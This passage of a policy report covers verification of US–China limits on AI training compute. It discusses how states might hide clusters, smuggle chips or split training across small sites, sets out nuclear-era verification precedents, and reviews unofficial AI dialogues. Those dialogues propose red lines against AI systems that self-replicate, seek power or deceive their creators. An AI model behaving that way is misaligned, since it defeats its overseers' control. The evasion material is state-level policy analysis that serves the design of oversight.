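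Even after setting aside every declared site, the verifier would still have to consider ordinary data centres that store files or run websites. Their cooling and power use look much like those of a hidden cluster, and a satellite cannot see which chips are in the servers. A hidden cluster would stand out from offices and warehouses but probably not from other data centres. It would be even harder to spot in a large factory that already had cooling towers.

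The purchase might be easier to notice than the building. At Rahman's prices for chips, servers and networking, the cluster would cost about $500 million. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending from its government's auditors, but a government could hide it in a military budget.

Newer chips make the cluster smaller. Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 chips in one cabinet, and Rahman lists its peak speed as 162 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. About 61 cabinets would match the 10,000 H100s. At roughly 130 kilowatts each, they would draw 8 megawatts, below the range where the satellite program was reliable. An operator that kept to 14 megawatts could instead finish the run in about 165 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the training time again.

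A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would need a larger and more visible building than an Nvidia cluster with the same computing power, though it would leave less evidence in American sales records. Epoch AI estimates the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 21 megawatts.

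### Chips that American records miss

American sales records do not cover Huawei's production, and outside estimates of it are difficult to compare. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could produce tens of millions of pieces of silicon a year for Huawei's Ascend processors if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. The estimates are compatible because a piece of silicon needs fast memory to become a useful AI chip, and Epoch AI considers this memory Huawei's main constraint in 2026. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count either component, but they might learn more by counting memory at the packaging plants than by counting silicon.

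The main difficulty is accounting for all the chips rather than finding large Chinese sites. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a site of about one gigawatt, which would be very hard to miss. But if the factories' output is uncertain by even a few per cent, nobody outside China can tell whether some of the chips went somewhere else.

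Smuggled chips create a different gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a difference of about 130 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10 and 80 per cent.

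Some of the evidence comes from the kind of accounting a verifier would use. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. This does not prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

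Chinese owners of chips that the United States has banned from export may have little reason to declare them. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, according to Epoch AI, but a declaration could expose the suppliers to American prosecution and cut off further deliveries. The Chinese government may not know where all the chips are. One solution would be an amnesty that let owners register chips without explaining how they got them. American prosecutors would probably dislike it, since the chips' serial numbers would be some of their best evidence.

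Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about 86 days. In May 2026, before Washington moved to restrict such rentals, Carnegie described them as legal. Counting China's chips by location or owner would leave out Tencent's cluster, so an agreement would also have to count chips by user, and the Japanese provider would have to disclose its customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring cloud companies to identify who is renting their chips.

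Beijing would also have trouble checking an American declaration. It would naturally start with Nvidia's sales records, but Washington could withhold or edit them. The United States also has many more chips, so the same percentage error would give Beijing much weaker assurance than it would give Washington. For example, a 1 per cent error would hide 100,000 chips in a count of 10 million, but only 10,000 in a count of one million.

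### Training across many small sites

Searching for buildings relies on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. Newer methods weaken that assumption because each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed corrections with the others, over an ordinary internet connection. Rahman simulated runs of up to two years in which no site had more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the reporting threshold in the strictest proposal he found. In his simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needed 34 such sites and $31 million of hardware, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

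The larger run looks like poor value. It would cost more than seven times as much as the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, and Rahman estimates that it would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evidence is also weaker at this scale. The largest published run of this kind that he found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and he took several of his efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He expects some uncertainty in the exact figures but not in the conclusion that distributed training can cross existing thresholds. The 10²⁵ FLOP run already seems cheap enough to concern a verifier.

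A state could also divide a training run among a few larger clusters of 1,000 chips, each still too small to recognise easily from above. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically.

Most proposed responses therefore focus on chips and people. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, whistle-blower programmes and short-notice inspections. He would also make operators register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, even if their chips are slow, because memory determines how large a model each site can train. He calculates that this rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ run by about half. He rates none of his measures as more than moderately effective against a state. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds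 that governments could lower the size threshold for monitoring, though this would make tracking more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman expects traffic monitoring to achieve very little, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade it.

Spreading the work across many sites increases the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues expect whistle-blowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful even when developers use small clusters. Thousands of sites need thousands of deliveries and many repairs, and if inspectors discover one site, it may lead them to others.

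### Asking for an inspection

None of these sources is likely to prove a violation alone, but together they can help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose one of 500 plausible buildings contains a hidden cluster, so each building starts with a 0.2 per cent chance. One building has unusually large cooling equipment, which is 20 times as common at hidden clusters as at other buildings. It also has a steady electrical load, which is 5 times as common, and has received unexplained deliveries of servers, which are 4 times as common. If the signs are independent, the odds that this building contains the cluster rise by a factor of 20 × 5 × 4 = 400, from 1:499 to 400:499, or a probability of about 44 per cent.

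That would be a weak basis for accusing a government of cheating but a good reason to ask for a visit. The signs may not be independent, since a building that uses power steadily also needs steady cooling. If the electricity reading adds nothing to the evidence from the cooling equipment, the probability is only about 14 per cent. Analysts in both countries would need to agree beforehand on how to combine such evidence, or they would dispute the statistics behind each request.

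The visit could be limited to checking whether the building contains AI chips. If it turns out to be a cold store, inspectors can leave without learning anything else about the business. The government requesting the visit would also want to rely on evidence it could show without exposing an informant, such as a commercial satellite image.

Someone would have to decide how many inspections each side could request. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow disagreed about the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban, and each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. A small quota may be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post on verification, applies a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds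 the expected gain. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the loss would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain. Deterrence could fail if a government believed that the hidden model would give it a decisive advantage.

The inspected government might also refuse a full inspection, perhaps because the building contains an unrelated military project. It could instead offer a partial visit with other equipment covered, or let inspectors measure the power supply and cooling from outside. If it rejected every alternative, the other government would still lack proof of a hidden cluster, but it could reasonably stop treating the declaration as complete.

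## What nuclear-era unofficial exchanges achieved on verification

American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Neither government trusted the other's word about nuclear weapons, and both feared that inspectors would also be spies. Some scientists took instruments to the other country to find out what an inspector could measure. Exchanges between Americans and Chinese involved more conversation and fewer measurements. Participants wrote most of the accounts of this work, so it is easier to establish what they did than how much they influenced their governments.

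### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada, 1986–1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it until 1990. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit and argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban on testing. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same.

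On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the project for the NRDC. He recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he first met Evgeniy Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president and Gorbachev's scientific adviser, at a workshop in Moscow a few days before the signing. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, or about $7 million today. It also lists Joseph Rotblat and Dorothy Hodgkin, the director and president of Pugwash, among the organisers of a group of British seismologists that the two sides wanted to include. Pugwash was mainly a channel for ideas, while the NRDC hired the project's seismologists and paid for the equipment.

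The Soviet authorities approved the stations in late May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986). Amramina and Pilipenko report in their Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed verification agreements with the United States. The American seismologists could work near the test site but not enter it.

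In November 1986 the State Department refused to let their Soviet colleagues into Nevada, so the Soviet scientists chose their station sites from documents. According to the NRDC, the administration would have let them in if they had also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method. Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle publicly criticised the project, but the NRDC said that others in the executive branch quietly encouraged it.

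Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground. Rock weakens these waves, some types more than others. To measure this effect, the scientists put instruments in boreholes about 100 metres deep, 200 to 300 kilometres from the test sites, and recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. They found that rock in Kazakhstan weakened the waves much less than rock in Nevada. At the same distance, a Soviet explosion would produce waves more than twice as strong as those from an American explosion of the same size. An analyst who assumed Kazakhstan was like Nevada would therefore overestimate the size of Soviet tests, and might accuse the Soviets of cheating when they had kept to the limit.

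Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations could detect explosions of about 10 tonnes, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit, and that Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres. Specialists could also tell explosions from earthquakes, because explosions produce more high-frequency waves. Two minutes before a planned blast in Kazakhstan, the recorder began to move, and many people thought that someone had fired too soon. A seismologist from the University of California, San Diego recognised the signal as a distant earthquake. The blast went off on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

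At Deep Springs, one of the American stations, Soviet engineers installed their own recorder next to the American one. Each side could then check the other's readings against those from equipment it had built. The proposed AI audits would work similarly, with both sides repeating a calculation on their own computers.

Specialists already knew most of what the project found, according to the seismologists whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed. The pair conclude that the project's main result was to show politicians and the public what seismology could do. In 1987 the scientists invited three members of Congress and several reporters to watch the explosions in Kazakhstan. A few days later Velikhov arranged for them to tour a disputed radar site in Siberia.

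The NRDC credited the project with helping to bring about a vote on 8 August 1986, in which the House of Representatives adopted its first binding moratorium, cutting off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. But the first American seismologists had left for Kazakhstan only a month earlier and had hardly any data yet, so any influence must have come mostly from the Soviet decision to let them in. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before a summit in Iceland, and the administration went on testing.

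### The governments' own experiment, 1988

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the US and Soviet governments agreed to hold an official Joint Verification Experiment. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) describes the plan, under which scientists from both countries would measure one nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September.

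The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method of measuring the size of an underground explosion. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a shaft beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. The cable has to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987), whereas the Soviets preferred to measure tremors from many miles away. Moscow had complained that such close access would let the Americans spy, but dropped the objection by the time of the summit (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*).

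The Nevada test cost $25 million, ten times the NRDC's budget for its first year. It gave each side information that private scientists could not have obtained. One American told the Los Angeles Times, "We have never seen Soviet yields before" (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

The official experiment had a much clearer effect on policy than the private one. It was meant to compare the two methods so that negotiators could finish the verification rules for the 1974 treaty. They did so, and the treaty was in force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The new rules allowed inspections at the site of an explosion and recordings from three seismic stations in the testing country's own network.

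The order of events only partly supports Amramina and Pilipenko's argument that the earlier seismic project had broken the deadlock. Reagan had invited the Soviets to see CORRTEX in April 1986, before the NRDC signed anything, and the official experiment tested the method his administration had wanted all along. Moscow gave up its objection. Washington also changed its position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Reagan administration had rejected the treaty over verification but began to negotiate new rules in 1987. The private project may have made foreign scientists near a test site seem less alarming, though that is hard to prove.

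The scientists also could not settle the question of Soviet cheating without the governments. Chemical explosions had suggested that the American estimates of Soviet tests were too high, but confirming this required nuclear explosions whose size was measured by a separate method. The two official tests provided these measurements, and specialists from both countries then concluded that the Soviets had never exceeded 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk.

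### A warhead on the Black Sea, 1989

Cochran and Velikhov agreed on their next project, a private experiment in verifying nuclear cruise missiles on ships, in spring 1988, on a flight back from a demonstration near the Nevada test site. Arms negotiators were arguing about these missiles, and critics of a ban said nobody could verify one. The US and Soviet governments had promised at their 1987 summit to run joint experiments on this problem too. Cochran (1989) complained that by November 1989 Washington had done nothing to keep the promise and had opposed the private experiment.

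Scientists disagreed about how far away a radiation detector could find a warhead. One Soviet academician claimed kilometres, while a joint American and Soviet study group calculated tens of metres. After Velikhov assured Cochran that he could use detectors on a real warhead, Cochran bought $70,000 worth of germanium detectors, which can distinguish gamma rays of very similar energies. Years later Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, told a colleague of Cochran's that he had strenuously objected to making the navy's warhead available, but Gorbachev had ordered it. This account is second-hand, but it is hard to imagine a lower official making that decision.

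On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile in its launch tubes. American and Soviet scientists carried out seven experiments on it with different detectors. The observers included a deputy foreign minister, a Soviet admiral, three members of Congress and reporters from two American newspapers. Cochran had learned the night before that his team could record for only 10 minutes. A KGB officer was there to enforce the limit, but with some added set-up and calibration periods the scientists collected about 24 minutes of data.

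The American detector, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, found it easily. A Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors found it from about 70 metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the helicopter system, which the Soviet Navy called Sovietnik. Cochran later heard in Moscow that the Soviets had used Sovietnik to spy on American ships. Two other Soviet detectors, including a large one on a truck, failed to find the warhead. The one on the truck could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. Scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby reactor could defeat the methods that had worked.

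The measurement was meant to show whether the tube contained a nuclear warhead, but one line in the gamma-ray data also showed that its uranium had come from used reactor fuel. Cochran's team believed that measuring for less than an hour would not reveal sensitive details of the design, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California then compared the data with a library of American warheads and, Cochran was told, worked out the warhead's general type. He thinks this did the Soviets no harm and says Chinese scientists may have done the same analysis.

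After the experiment, Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he thought Moscow would remove its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships if Washington did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989. One of his three reasons was that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement.

Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal anyway, and Gorbachev followed within days. Neither side asked for a treaty or joint verification. The political situation had changed far more than the detectors had, which is some evidence against the view that governments hold back mainly because they lack good ways to check each other. Cochran argues that a demonstration in front of politicians and the press has far more political impact than a report, but he does not claim that his experiment caused the withdrawal.

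### How to hide the measurement

Livermore could analyse the warhead because the American team took the full gamma-ray data home. An information barrier is meant to prevent this. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, explains that in its simplest form the barrier compares detector data with criteria agreed in advance and shows only a pass or a fail. If inspectors want to know whether a sealed container holds a certain kind of plutonium, a detector in a closed box records the gamma rays, a computer in the same box compares them with the criteria, and the inspectors see only a green or a red light. The proposed audits of AI work that release only a pass or a fail follow the same idea.

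In warhead inspections, as with monitoring devices for AI chips, the host fears leaks and the inspectors fear rigged results, so Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007 to hide sensitive data from inspectors. They also had a legal reason to hide the data. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a nuclear state to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not show Norwegian inspectors the details of a warhead.

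Britain and Norway also rehearsed an inspection. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state called Torland, and Britain played its non-nuclear neighbour, Luvania. During a first visit in December 2008, the teams negotiated what the inspectors could see. The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling of a single imaginary warhead, according to the UK government. The two countries reversed roles in 2010. They gave much of their attention to managed access, the rules that let inspectors into a sensitive building without exposing everything in it. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes the work as building trust in an area that posed significant technical and political challenges for both countries.

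Swapping roles was a good idea because it showed British officials, who would normally guard the warheads, how little an inspector sees. But the two countries were allies, their own ministries supervised the test, and the warhead in the exercise contained no secrets. An American and Chinese team could copy the method, but it could not assume the same goodwill.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

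Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists grew out of civilian research in the 1970s. A Chinese physicist who had visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory later arranged for its scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depths at China's test site, which later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests. In return, the Americans offered their expertise in accounting for nuclear material and monitoring arms control.

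In July 1994 a State Department official asked for a regular programme. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how it worked. Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories that took part. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Both sides called the programme unofficial, and no government officials joined the exchanges. But a group from six US departments and agencies supervised the American side, and until 1998 a military commission approved and paid for the Chinese side.

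The largest project, scheduled for July 1998 near Beijing, was a demonstration of how to guard and count nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. This was about as close as the programme came to verification, but it concerned how China protected its own material and did not let Americans check a Chinese declaration.

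Secrecy limited what the Chinese would share, as their response to a 1996 American proposal shows. The Americans suggested comparing seismic recordings of ordinary mining explosions in the two countries, to help monitor the coming ban on nuclear tests. Measurements of this kind had helped to clear the Soviets of cheating. The weapons academy said the work was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the recordings might allow others to work out how large those tests had been. Its worry was reasonable, given what the Americans had learned from visiting the tunnels.

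The programme helped American scientists understand China's nuclear complex, but its influence on Chinese policy is less clear. In August 1997 it held a workshop in Beijing on export controls. China issued new rules on nuclear technology exports that same week, so the workshop can hardly have caused them, though Prindle thought it would help scientists apply them.

The exchanges stopped in 1998 or 1999 (accounts differ) over allegations of espionage. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had sought the designs of modern American warheads. The committee judged that Chinese intelligence had concentrated on four American laboratories, including all three that took part in the exchanges. It also alleged that visits had helped China identify scientists to target.

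Di Capua (1999), who worked at Livermore, defended the programme in *The Cox Report and the US*. He argued that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the start, and that the committee had ignored the steps they took to manage it. But government auditors had warned as early as 1988 about foreign visitors entering the laboratories without proper controls, according to a US official's briefing published by the Acronym Institute (1999). The best-known espionage case of the period, against the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee, collapsed in 2000. None of this establishes whether the exchange leaked anything important. The committee complained that the government had never properly weighed the benefits of such visits against the risks, and without that assessment the programme's defenders had little evidence to cite when the scandal broke.

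Some cooperation continued in less sensitive areas. Sandia National Laboratories' *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) covers later joint work to secure nuclear and radioactive materials under a civilian agreement. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang called for the laboratories to resume their exchanges, starting with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

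### A glossary and 22 meetings

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, has held talks on arms control with a group of Chinese scientists since 1988. The two groups were still meeting in 2020, long after the laboratory exchange had ended. Their most concrete product is the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which covers about 1,000 terms. The plan was to translate all of them and define about 100. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reports that one of the hardest was "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon that lets a weaker side defeat a stronger one. The American agency in charge of nuclear weapons sponsored the work.

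In 2015 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France published an official nuclear glossary. The National Academies say the scientists' earlier glossary led to it. Santoro (2022), an American organiser of other talks with China, more cautiously calls the official glossary a similar effort under Chinese leadership. The scientists' glossary was available to the officials and may well have saved them work, even if it did not lead to the official one.

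Participants in the most ambitious unofficial nuclear dialogue, a series of Track 1.5 meetings from 2004 to 2019, also spent much of their time on definitions. According to Roberts (2020) in *Taking Stock*, the Pentagon spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, or about $230,000 each, with half held in Beijing and half in Hawaii. In the same volume, the retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu recalls that the Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants to more than 80. Officers from China's nuclear missile force at first sat silently at the back and later gave papers.

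Santoro and Gromoll, who regularly took part in the series, review it in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). The two sides took four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. They also understood "strategic stability" to cover the whole balance of power, and wondered whether the Americans were trying to stop China's rise. As the participants got to know one another, the Chinese became willing to say which subjects Beijing was debating, and sometimes disagreed among themselves in front of the Americans.

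The Americans valued this, but they also wanted the meetings to lead to official talks. That happened once, when officials from the two defence ministries met in 2008. China cancelled a second meeting over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States suspended the unofficial series in 2019 because China still refused to begin an official dialogue, had not managed to host the meetings due in Beijing in 2018 and 2019, and was sending less senior people. Yao regards the series as successful because it deepened understanding, which she considers worthwhile in itself, but its American sponsors increasingly thought it was not leading to official talks.

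The series is a weak precedent for verification because participants discussed papers and took part in tabletop exercises, but did not build or test anything that could have checked a declaration. There is still interest in moving closer to government. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that participants at a 2025 meeting with Chinese experts on preventing the mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons wanted to raise their own dialogue to Track 1.5.

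### How far AI compute resembles these cases

The nuclear record offers little evidence that outsiders can change a government's mind about verification by themselves. Gorbachev already wanted an agreement when he let the Americans in, and the State Department asked for the exchange with the Chinese laboratories. Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control scholar who took part in such dialogues, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2011 that they had proved important during the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996. That is a participant's judgement, and any influence the dialogues had is hard to separate from that of the official talks under way at the time. Unofficial work seems to have helped most when a leader already wanted results and needed evidence to use against sceptics.

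The objects to be measured also differ:

| | Underground test | Warhead on a ship | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | No explosion exceeded 150 kilotons | This launch tube holds no warhead | These chips performed no large training run |
| Evidence from outside | Seismic waves, hundreds of kilometres away | Radiation, up to about 70 metres away in the 1989 test | Heat and power use, which do not identify the program |
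| How to hide a violation | Explode the device in a large cavity | Shield the warhead | Disguise the work or move it elsewhere |
| What inspectors might learn | Bomb sizes and local geology | Features of the design | Model weights, training methods, customers' data |
| Who controls access | The state | The state | Usually a company, under its government's laws |

A declared data centre is more like the *Slava* than a test site, because inspectors have to get close. Nuclear scientists could also measure how well a method of cheating could work. In 1966 the Americans set off a nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi to see how much the cavity would muffle it. Amramina and Pilipenko report that it weakened the lower-frequency seismic waves about 60-fold, when theory had predicted 200-fold, and the higher-frequency waves even less. The physics behind that result will not change, but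 nothing comparable limits how well a programmer can disguise a training run, so engineers would have to keep trying to fool their own detectors.

Secrecy is a greater problem for AI in one way, because a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips, while data from a warhead may only tell a rival something about its design. But secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing the checks themselves. Cochran needed a real warhead for his experiment, whereas engineers can try out most AI checks on a published model that has no secrets, and move to valuable models only if the equipment proves reliable.

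Private ownership could also both hinder and help verification. In 1989 the Soviet state owned the ship, the missile and the laboratories, so one order from Gorbachev was enough to grant access. An American president would have to persuade a company to open its data centre, or find a legal power to compel it. But a willing company can offer researchers a rack of its own chips, whereas the NRDC could never have bought a warhead. Inviting Chinese engineers to work on that rack might still require the US government's permission, and the fate of the laboratory exchange suggests that organisers should get their security rules approved before they begin.

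The largest difference may be how quickly a limit on AI compute would go out of date. A limit of 150 kilotons meant much the same in 1990 as in 1974, so the treaty was still useful after a 16-year wait. The Americans and Chinese in the Track 1.5 series needed four or five years just to agree on what their basic terms meant. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the estimate Erben and colleagues use, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years and about 180 in five.

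## US–China unofficial channels on AI and how close they came to verification

Americans and Chinese had been discussing AI unofficially for more than four years when their governments held their first official meeting on it in May 2024. Four unofficial channels have published enough to compare, mostly on military uses of AI, its general safety, or trade. Verification comes up less often, and none of the four has announced a joint test of equipment for verifying AI compute.

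Participants can name verification as a goal in a joint statement, agree on terms such as what counts as training, discuss methods, or test equipment together. Cole and Chen discussed methods when they worked out how an operator might move labels from one chip to another, and American and Soviet scientists tested equipment together on the *Slava*. These steps form a rough scale, since each usually takes more work and trust than the one before. A group can take them out of order, for example by discussing network taps before it has defined training. But if it tested the taps without a definition, the two teams might look at the same readings and disagree about whether the check had worked.

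### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has met more often than any other channel. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds since October 2019 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The teams meet in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the work, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, introduced a public event about the dialogue in January 2025 (Brookings transcript, 2025). But the teams mostly work quietly, which they hoped would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

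By early 2024 the teams had agreed on several points about military AI, including that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These are principles rather than verifiable claims. An inspector could not confirm the second without seeing how a country's nuclear command works, which neither government is likely to permit.

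The work most relevant to verification is a pair of glossaries. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams compared definitions of six terms, including "weapons systems" and "autonomy and automation". Each team set out what its own government's agencies had published so that everyone could see the differences, and they did not look for a shared definition. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared that August, and the Chinese team published its half separately.

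The American definition of a weapons system includes the personnel and services needed to operate it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) uses "weapons and equipment" as a general term for weapons, weapon systems and related technical equipment. If the teams ever defined AI compute, a similar difference could determine whether the term covers computing services a company rents abroad.

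The teams then turned to terms about risk. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 such terms at their 12th round, in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary the next month and one more in January 2026.

Some of the American definitions are exact. One test for a catastrophic risk is whether an event would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, which is about 70 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. An event that permanently harmed 100 million people would therefore meet this test in the United States but not in China. The definition has a second test, based on damage to infrastructure and the environment. Seemingly neutral thresholds like this one, and like limits on training compute, can affect two countries differently.

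The Brookings glossary has no entry for compute, training runs or verification. The nearest entries are "dual-use technology", which mentions high-end electronics, and "AI lifecycle", which includes training a model as one step.

Parallel glossaries would also meet only part of what verification needs. If the two differed on whether reinforcement-learning attempts count as training, publishing both would usefully expose the difference. But a limit on training needs a single definition, which the teams would have to negotiate, and their method has so far let them avoid that.

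Verification appears mainly as an obstacle in the essays by Xiao and colleagues. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, writes that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust complicate dialogue about AI and nuclear weapons. He would look for cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as assessing cross-border risks. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, lists confidence-building measures, which are limited steps meant to reduce suspicion, among the subjects of Track II talks. A visit to a data centre could be one such measure, but those Xiao proposes concern military AI and cyber stability, not chips.

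### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Verification has been more prominent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two from Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The dialogues are neither strictly bilateral nor strictly unofficial. Many participants come from Britain, Canada and elsewhere, and the signatories have included a senior manager at Singapore's government agency for digital technology.

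At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, or kinds of AI system that nobody should develop. These included systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

These red lines, like a promise not to train a "dangerous" model, are too vague for a verifier to check as written. The one on deception, for instance, needs a test that both sides accept. Compute verification might show that inspectors had tested the right model, but not whether the test worked.

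The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, had verification on its agenda. The participants' statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), supports independent research on verification. Gardels prints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted new funds for research on AI safety and verification, and wanted those funds to grow eventually to a third of global spending on AI research and development. For comparison, grants that year for monitoring devices that engineers could attach to chips came to $4.1 million.

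The signatories expected the first methods to let a state check what AI developers reported about the safety of their models. Later methods might let one state check another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". Possible tools included independent audits, audit trails in software and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips". The signatories asked for "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification methods" so that other countries would trust the results.

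This is the most specific language on compute that any of the four channels has published. It covers a claim that inspectors could check, namely a declared training run, and some ways of checking it. But the signatories did not say how large a run must be to count as significant, and the thresholds in European and Californian law differ by a factor of ten. They also did not say who would do the stress-testing, on what hardware, or when.

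The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people. Participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI may do. According to the organisers' summary, these would be "supported by an international body to coordinate on standards and verification". The goal now includes verifiability, and a permanent body is a more definite proposal than a research fund. However, the summary is vaguer about compute than the Venice statement, because it mentions neither chips nor training runs. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

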